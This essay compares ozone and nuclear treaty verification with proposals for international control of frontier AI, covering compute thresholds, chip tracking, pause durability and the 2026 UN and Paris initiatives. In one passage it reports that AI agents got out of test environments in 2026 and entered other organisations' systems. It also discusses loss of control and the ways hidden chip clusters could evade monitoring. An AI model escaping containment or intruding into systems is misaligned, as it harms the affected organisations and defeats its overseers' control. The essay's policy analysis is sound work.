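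The trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, then stopped selling to them, and also banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 10 units, and that it loses 0.2 units of trade for each member that shuts it out. Once the treaty has more than 50 members, staying out costs more than joining, and each new member makes staying out more expensive for countries still outside. South Korea, which had been expanding its own CFC production, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join, but followed the limits anyway, partly to protect its exports. The restrictions also made it unprofitable to move a CFC factory to a country outside the treaty.

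Poorer countries had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer, and China and India held back from joining the Montreal Protocol until its members promised to pay. The Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, covers the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. If a refrigerator factory in Egypt needs new machinery and a more expensive gas, the fund pays the difference. Seven richer and seven poorer countries sit on its committee, and decisions put to a vote need a majority of each group. The fund has spent more than four billion dollars.

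Substitutes made it easier to phase out CFCs. Chemical companies developed HCFCs, which break down sooner and do much less harm to ozone, and then HFCs, which contain no chlorine. Some refrigerators now use isobutane, and electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs too.

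Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances it lists. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In a NASA simulation of a world without the treaty, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

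When a member has failed to comply, the others have mostly helped it. Russia missed the 1996 deadline in the confusion after the Soviet collapse, and donor countries paid to close its last CFC factories, which shut in 2000.

### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

CFC-11 is the gas that foam makers used to blow bubbles into insulation. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists can check such reports without entering anyone's factory, because the gas collects in the air and disappears at a known rate:

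emissions = yearly change in the stock + stock ÷ lifetime

The air held roughly 5.5 million tonnes of the gas around 2010, and the gas lasts about 52 years on average, so some 106,000 tonnes broke down each year. If the stock fell by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been about 56,000 tonnes. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings explained emissions of about that size.

After 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell much more slowly. Stephen Montzka of the American government's atmospheric agency and his colleagues reported in 2018 that changing winds could explain only part of this. The rest implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, which was too sudden an increase to come from leaks in old foam. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then telephoned and visited Chinese foam companies. People at 18 of them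 admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam.

In 2019, tracing by Matthew Rigby and colleagues pointed to eastern China. They used a wind model to follow polluted air back from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the source of all of the increase because few stations were downwind of the other possible sources.

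The Chinese government at first doubted that the few illegal workshops it had found could explain so much gas. But it sent out inspectors, demolished production sites, prosecuted foam makers and promised its own monitoring network. Global emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to about 52,000 in 2019, roughly their level before the increase.

Simon Dalby, another reviewer in the roundtable on Blake and Gilman's book, sees the ozone treaty as support for their view that governance should focus on practices instead of territorial units. The treaty does regulate a practice, but stopping the illegal CFC-11 emissions depended on a territorial state with firm control over its provinces. It also helped that the offenders were small firms whose product Beijing could easily do without. Nobody knows how the government would have responded if the gas had come from its missile programme.

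### What nuclear inspectors may do

The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites on behalf of its member states. It carries out most of its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, may have nuclear weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promise never to acquire them, and in return may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

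Countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check all their nuclear material. Each state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and gives the agency the designs of its plants. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to notice if 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, goes missing, because that is about enough for one bomb.

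Inspectors who check only declared material can miss a secret plant, as they did in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore drew up an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at a day's notice and swab surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. About 140 countries apply it, but others, including Iran, do not.

Nuclear inspections depend on the consent of the inspected government at every stage. A government chooses whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Additional Protocol, may reject individual inspectors, and controls their visas and their access to sites. It can also leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea joined in 1985, refused a special inspection in 1993, expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The board of the International Atomic Energy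 Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers each have a veto.

Even so, the record is better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled six weapons, joined the treaty in 1991 and let inspectors examine its records. Inspection is only part of the explanation, since American protection gave countries such as Germany and Japan another reason to do without a bomb. But a government that wants to stay non-nuclear needs a way to know that its neighbours are doing the same.

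### The regime after the 2026 review conference

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it about every five years, and a final document needs everyone's agreement. In May 2026 the conference failed to produce one for the third time in a row. The last success was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle to agreement was a sentence in the eight-page draft declaring that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Negotiators had already cut much else. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*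 (2026), the cuts included the concerns about North Korea and the direct call for the United States and Russia to replace New START.

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure disastrous. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, is calmer and notes that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found that the parties were still divided over disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The deadlock does not directly affect inspections, because the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 and the inspection agreements continue without a final document.

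Events in Iran have done more damage. Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By the agency's measure, that is enough for about ten bombs, though Iran would have to enrich it further to make an efficient weapon. Iran had also just declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day Israel attacked. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

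Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other Iranian facility (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore cannot conclude that Iran has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, though this is not evidence that Iran has used the material in weapons. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026), and inspectors are still waiting for access.

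Each side can cite the inspection system in its own defence. Western governments point out that the board found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the first strikes. Iran replies that two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, bombed sites that were open to inspectors. Other governments may conclude that declaring a plant helps an enemy target it. If enough of them do, the agency will have less to inspect, even without any state leaving the treaty.

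### Creatures of states, and the gaps between them

Blake and Gilman complain that existing global agencies act on their member states' wishes instead of on what the problem requires. Iran's refusal to admit IAEA inspectors supports their complaint. But Iran could also refuse a planetary body with binding powers, unless that body had soldiers to force entry or could offer something Iran wanted. The ozone treaty could offer countries trade and money. The IAEA offers help with nuclear energy, which is worth little to a government that wants nuclear weapons or has just been bombed.

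Overlapping agreements also let people exploit the gaps between them. Ostrom lists "leakage", in which a factory leaves a strict country for a lax one, among the dangers of her own approach, along with unqualified inspectors and free riding. She also describes a fraud-like scheme involving HCFC-22, a common substitute for CFCs under the ozone treaty. Making HCFC-22 produces a waste gas, HFC-23, and a tonne of it warms the climate as much as more than 11,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies in poorer countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23 and sell them to companies in richer ones. The credits were worth almost twice as much as the HCFC-22, so some firms appear to have produced the waste gas in order to be paid for destroying it.

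This example is also a problem for Ostrom's critics, because the rules came from a worldwide treaty. Better rules can close some gaps. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013, and since January it has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement. The charge reduces the gain from moving a steelworks abroad, much as the Montreal trade restrictions did for CFC factories.

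### How easy was ozone?

The United States had good reason to act on ozone even if nobody else did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1987 that cutting CFCs unilaterally would bring the country more than a trillion dollars in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. No large country has faced such a favorable balance of benefits and costs on carbon dioxide. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements.

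However, the treaty made the problem easier. DuPont had dropped its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Governments that wait for a cheap alternative before agreeing on limits may wait longer than necessary.

Four conditions seem to have mattered most: there were few places to control, outsiders could detect a breach, there was time to correct it, and users could manage without the product. Other technologies with planetary effects meet some of these conditions.

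| | Few places to control? | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Time to correct it? | Can users do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, a few dozen factories | Yes, from air samples | Years | Yes, with cheap substitutes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, enrichment and plutonium plants | Often only with access | Weeks or months, if inspectors are there | Not if a government thinks only a bomb will protect it |
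| Carbon dioxide | No, more than a billion engines and boilers | Yes, from fuel records and satellites | Some, but much of the harm lasts for centuries | Increasingly, as solar power and batteries get cheaper |
| Reflective particles | Yes, a few airfields | Yes | Yes, if the flights have not gone on for long | Yes, but only by living with more heat or cutting emissions |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes, for now | Probably not | Perhaps none | Yes, because medicines need only single mirror molecules |

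Reflective particles are the most similar case to CFCs. Trade restrictions might well deter a medium-sized country from spraying alone, since it would need its trading partners more than they needed it, but would be much less likely to stop the United States or China. For carbon dioxide, agreements on one industry at a time look more promising than a single limit on all emissions. Steel, for example, has a few hundred large producers, and substitutes are beginning to appear.

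Mirror bacteria would need controls closer to the IAEA's, with laboratory inspections and records of every long strand of mirror DNA, and these controls would have to work before the first breach. They would be easier to agree on now than later, because no one yet earns income from mirror cells. The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol had to overcome a CFC industry that already had factories and customers.

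## Artificial intelligence and proposals for international control

The companies that build artificial intelligence already have customers in most countries, so anyone seeking an international limit on their work faces an established industry, as the negotiators of the ozone treaty did. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. Writers on governance see it as a new case of von Neumann's problem, because a few companies in a few countries build these systems and people anywhere can use them or be harmed by them.

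Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that few companies can supply such chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. At the training stage, AI resembles uranium enrichment more than a virus, because it depends on large facilities and on equipment that few companies can make.

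A finished AI model is a file. A company can let people use it over the internet or publish the weights, and once it publishes the weights, no government can recall the copies. People can also run a model as an agent, which plans and carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision and may reach computers in other countries.

Many harms from AI stay within one country, and national courts can deal with cases such as hiring software that treats women unfairly. The international proposals address other dangers, such as a model that helps someone design a chemical or biological weapon, or one that its developers can no longer control. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that national rules may fail to manage such risks even at home, because people can use foreign models and the effects of foreign accidents can cross the border.

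In 2026 AI agents got out of companies' test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. The European Commission has since asked Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August the European Union's AI Act has allowed the Commission to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

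The Commission's power illustrates Goldsmith's argument about the internet. The Commission has no authority over a data centre in Texas, but it can act on the company's business in Europe. That works only on companies that want European customers, and the Commission is acting after the agents got out. Some lawyers also argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

### Four institutions proposed in 2023

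Ho and colleagues divided the tasks that an international system might perform among four possible bodies. Some of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies that such bodies would oversee.

| Proposed body | Main task | Existing model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build agreement among experts on benefits and dangers | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little settled science, and political pressure |
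| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Keeping up with the technology and persuading countries to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | People can misuse the same systems, and many countries lack the infrastructure to use them |
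| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models, and drawing researchers away from them |

Only the second body could constrain a government, and Ho and colleagues thought monitoring compliance between major rivals would be very hard. They hoped that rivals might still share an interest in keeping advanced systems safe. They listed the Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946, as a precedent for the Collaborative, since both would hold a dangerous technology in common and share its safer uses.

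In their 2021 study of the 1946 plans, Zaidi and Dafoe drew lessons for powerful technologies in general. They thought secrecy would probably matter a great deal and might do harm. In their view, public opinion could push governments towards cooperation, but it was poorly informed and easy to manipulate, and scientists could be very influential if they understood politics. Zaidi and Dafoe expected governments to muddle through, with little grand strategy.

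Private ownership makes AI harder to bring under international control than atomic technology was in 1946. The American government owned the atomic technology it offered to share, but private companies own the leading AI models, so a government would have to bring its own companies under control before it could promise anything to a rival.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Most of the newer proposals would limit computing power, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. They measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligence as likely to cause human extinction. It would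 ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Some companies had already exceeded the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and checking would go roughly as follows:

1. Governments find the existing AI chips and gather them in monitored facilities. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, anywhere else. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
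2. Inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored facility.
3. Inspectors watch what the chips do, so that companies can go on running existing models without training stronger ones.
4. Intelligence agencies look for hidden facilities, and each side may check the other independently.

The second step is the easiest because so few companies make the chips. For the third, inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras and measure the electricity a facility uses and the data that pass between its chips. They could also rerun part of the declared work. If an owner divides its records into equal segments and falsifies one in a hundred, inspectors who rerun 300 segments chosen at random have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of catching at least one false record. If inspectors remained unsure, they could cut the power to the building.

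Checks on chips do not show whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where trained inspectors make physical measurements against objective standards. Researchers have no comparable test to predict what harm an AI system might do. Proposals therefore use the number of operations as a stand-in for danger, and writers disagree about where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a ban, and found limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes what it calls a "Compute Pause Button", with a limit of 10²⁵.

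The thousandfold disagreement over the limit matters because a high limit would leave most companies alone but might allow a dangerous model, while a low one would put thousands of harmless projects under inspection. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins and they think setting it too high would be the worse mistake.

### What would escape

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but the large data centres it identified housed only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch searched only for big sites, so an intelligence agency could find far more. Koopmanschap and Barten still think roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred facilities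 of 10,000 chips each.

A facility with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling towers that look unusual on a building of its size. In one test, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Even large sites might escape notice if a government hid them.

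These sizes matter because even a small facility could complete a run that Scher and colleagues want to ban. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 1,000 of them would complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the size at which the proposed ban applies, in about twelve days, and 100 would need about four months. Sixteen would take about two years, which explains the low limit on unmonitored chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that progress in linking distant computers could make even small clusters useful for a large run.

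Better training methods would weaken the limit further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below even the threshold for monitoring. They therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well. They think perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check what those people are doing.

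The restrictions on research are the weakest part of the plan because a few people can develop an idea in private, without the heat or cooling towers that would make their work easier to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check compliance with such limits, but warns that this work could also help people evade them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their best argument is that without such restrictions, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which they think would be worse.

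The limits would not affect models that companies had already trained. If one of these were dangerous, governments would also have to control its use, which Scher and colleagues think would be more intrusive. They published their draft in November 2025 and warned that delay would weaken it, and companies have since trained much stronger models.

Scher and colleagues would use export controls and sanctions against countries that defied the agreement, and would disrupt their work by other means if those failed. Such pressure might stop a small state that depended on imported chips. Using it against the United States or China would be far more dangerous, so between those two countries the agreement would rest on deterrence, as the 1946 plan would have.

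### How long a pause could last

Even if inspectors found every chip, an agreement might weaken with time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models two rivals, with the follower six months behind the leader. Gan starts with the case in which only the leader stops. The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less to copy, so it takes twelve months to catch up rather than six.

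Now suppose both stop but keep installing chips, and computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly starts again, it has more chips for the same task. At the start of the pause it would need twelve months to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the breach and respond. To deter cheating, the leader has to spend more on monitoring, until the burden of the agreement outweighs its benefits for a country.

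In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. It would last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but if monitoring cost twice as much, neither country would have reason to sign. The agreement lasts 25.5 months if both sides commit to the same verified safety research during the pause. In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. On Gan's numbers, monitoring would have to become much cheaper for a pause to last that long.

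The numbers are illustrative and rest on assumptions such as a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed. The cost of monitoring also excludes what a country might lose by letting a rival inspect its data centres. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. It suggests limiting chip production as a remedy, since time runs out because chips accumulate. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would do this.

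An agreement also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found none that specified when its work would be finished. Most only include rules for how an unhappy member may leave. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide what conditions would make it safe to relax the limits. A panel of experts could decide sooner, but governments might see its decision as a loss of sovereignty and refuse to join.

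Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, so that the others could respond before a new competitor overtook them. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Easy withdrawal makes it easier to join and gives a government less reason to cheat secretly, but in a crisis it might also start a race to leave. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a notice period can do little once a government has decided to leave.

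### Rules at home, and duties that already exist

Some writers think governments should start with domestic measures. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misused their models. Several certifiers would compete to find the best methods, and safeguards would discourage them from attracting developers with lenient standards.

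Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He notes that many rules based on the size of a training run would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. This is also a problem for the treaty proposals. Ball would instead regulate the companies, including their research and internal practices. He wants "a modicum of order" because he thinks complete control is impossible.

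His approach has a great advantage over a treaty because the United States could adopt it alone. American companies build many of the strongest models, so a good American system would cover much of the danger. However, it would not bind developers in other countries, and any American company could decline to join. When several companies could each release a dangerous model, the most optimistic one may do so even if the others decide against it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

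Strict rules in one country could backfire if a rival kept racing. In Gan's model, two of the domestic rules lower the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the chance of one for the world as a whole, because they let the follower catch up when both have very capable systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. Neither finding counts against light rules such as outside testing, which take a company little time.

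Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, even though nobody can say how likely it is to cause human extinction. Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the possible harm is serious and irreversible. In their view, this is now a general principle of international law and applies to the risk of extinction from AI. Human rights law also requires states to protect life, including from threats that private companies create.

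Under their argument, states would have a duty without a new treaty, but lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so they apply less well to dangers that threaten foreigners, though extinction would include the state's own people. The no-harm rule might fill this gap because it covers low chances of disaster and protects people abroad. A government that let its companies build dangerous systems without safeguards would have trouble proving due diligence. Under either duty, a government would still decide how much regulation was enough, and a court could judge the result only with that government's consent.

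### Who would hold the controls

Any body strong enough to enforce a limit on AI would also be powerful in other ways. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments would centralise AI chips and track researchers. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and other countries would be subject to its decisions. The draft allows the council to expand, but Scher and colleagues prefer a small one because it could change the rules quickly.

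Scher and colleagues concede that some of these powers could serve an authoritarian government, but argue that the danger is greater without an agreement, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They also think that safeguards such as narrow mandates and transparency could limit abuse. These arguments rebut the charge that the treaty is uniquely dangerous, but they are less reassuring to people who doubt that superintelligence is close, because they would be accepting new government powers to prevent an event that might not happen.

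UN Secretary-General António Guterres has made the concentration of power one of his main themes. In February he said in New Delhi that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires" (UN India, 2026). He wants the countries most exposed to have a say in the rules rather than merely adapt to them (ABC Color, *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA*, 2026).

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked what should happen if an AI agent hacked a bank in her country. She said that the laboratory that built the model should be accountable, and agreed that governments should be able to cut off access to models in an emergency (UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*). Ball's protection from lawsuits could disadvantage such a bank if it had to sue in American courts over a user's actions.

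Small states can block an online service within their borders, but few can test a model or deal with a serious attack. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The UN scientific panel on AI emphasises testing models in local languages, since many models perform worse, and may be less safe, in African languages and Caribbean creoles.

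Some countries outside the race have more influence than Barbados. The Netherlands could refuse to sell ASML's machines, and South Korea has two of the three companies that make the fast memory. Taiwan matters most, because of TSMC, but it is not a UN member and probably could not join a UN treaty. It might follow limits on chips without joining the treaty, as it did with the ozone treaty. China's claim to Taiwan would further complicate an agreement on AI.

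Access to markets could be another source of influence. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in a message to a UN summit in November that companies should have to accept common safety principles to get it, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. The Montreal Protocol used trade in a similar way, but CFCs had cheap substitutes. A country that shut out the leading AI companies might fall behind its competitors, so the threat would be credible only if a large group of countries made it together.

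### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Governments have come closest to building the first of the four bodies that Ho and colleagues described. In 2024 an advisory body of experts recommended an international scientific panel, a regular global dialogue, a small UN office for AI and a fund for poorer countries, according to the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in 2025.

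In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports. It also found that AI was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. The panel can assess evidence but cannot make rules. The first dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres said that 111 of the countries attending had never taken part in discussions of AI governance.

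Many in China favour building on this system. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the China-based World Internet Conference, had contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and a co-leader from the University of Cambridge. It recommends a framework centred on the United Nations, arguing that AI will affect every country and that separate national rules can do little to restrain it. It also argues that export controls are reducing the room for cooperation. China has separately proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

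A framework under the United Nations would give every country a voice, unlike a two-member council. But talks among more than 190 governments could take years, and the countries that build frontier models could ignore the result. The most inclusive proposals therefore tend to be weak, while those with strong enforcement give most of the power to two governments.

### The Paris Call and those who did not sign

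On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, company executives and researchers. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which cites the Canadian prime minister's office. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

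ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the commitments. Developers of advanced models promised to tell the public about known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and be able to interrupt them. The signatories are to put non-sensitive test results in a shared public collection and warn one another about serious incidents, including possible losses of control. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

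That last promise addresses the question Mottley raised about the bank, but the call does not explain how anyone would enforce it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The American treasury secretary attended the meeting, so the government evidently wanted to follow the discussion without committing itself. Anthropic and OpenAI did sign, so two of the leading developers have made a public promise even though their own government has made none.

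### Bridgetown and the one-year call

The United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing the risks of AI, with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common ways of testing models, basic requirements for transparency, and independent evaluation of the most advanced models.

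Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules. According to Head Topics, the UN envoy for digital technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the proposed framework would help countries build their own safety systems. The agenda left out military uses of AI, although Guterres used the occasion to repeat his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

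A voluntary framework could still be useful. If countries tested models the same way and described incidents in the same terms, a regulator in Kenya could rely on a report from Norway, and a small country would not have to start from nothing. The framework would also make a later treaty easier to draft, but it could not stop a government or company that wanted to go ahead with a dangerous system. Gill also pointed to a separate call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. Thirty-two states and the European Commission have signed it, so there is some support for going further.

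### What the United States and China have done instead

In September President Trump brought together AI executives, who accepted a voluntary code of conduct on safety. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes their agreement as mainly self-regulation. The same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for slower development and stricter safety measures, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta, whose cooperation a voluntary code most needs, want to continue at full speed.

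On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but people in other countries could still use a Chinese model through a website or an app. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

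Export controls, such as the American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, let a government decide what leaves its territory. They may slow a rival and keep some dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. They would not stop a model running in a data centre at home from causing harm abroad.

Any binding agreement depends most on American and Chinese consent, and neither government has offered to let the other inspect its data centres. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the year he asked for will end under his successor. He intends to advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI.
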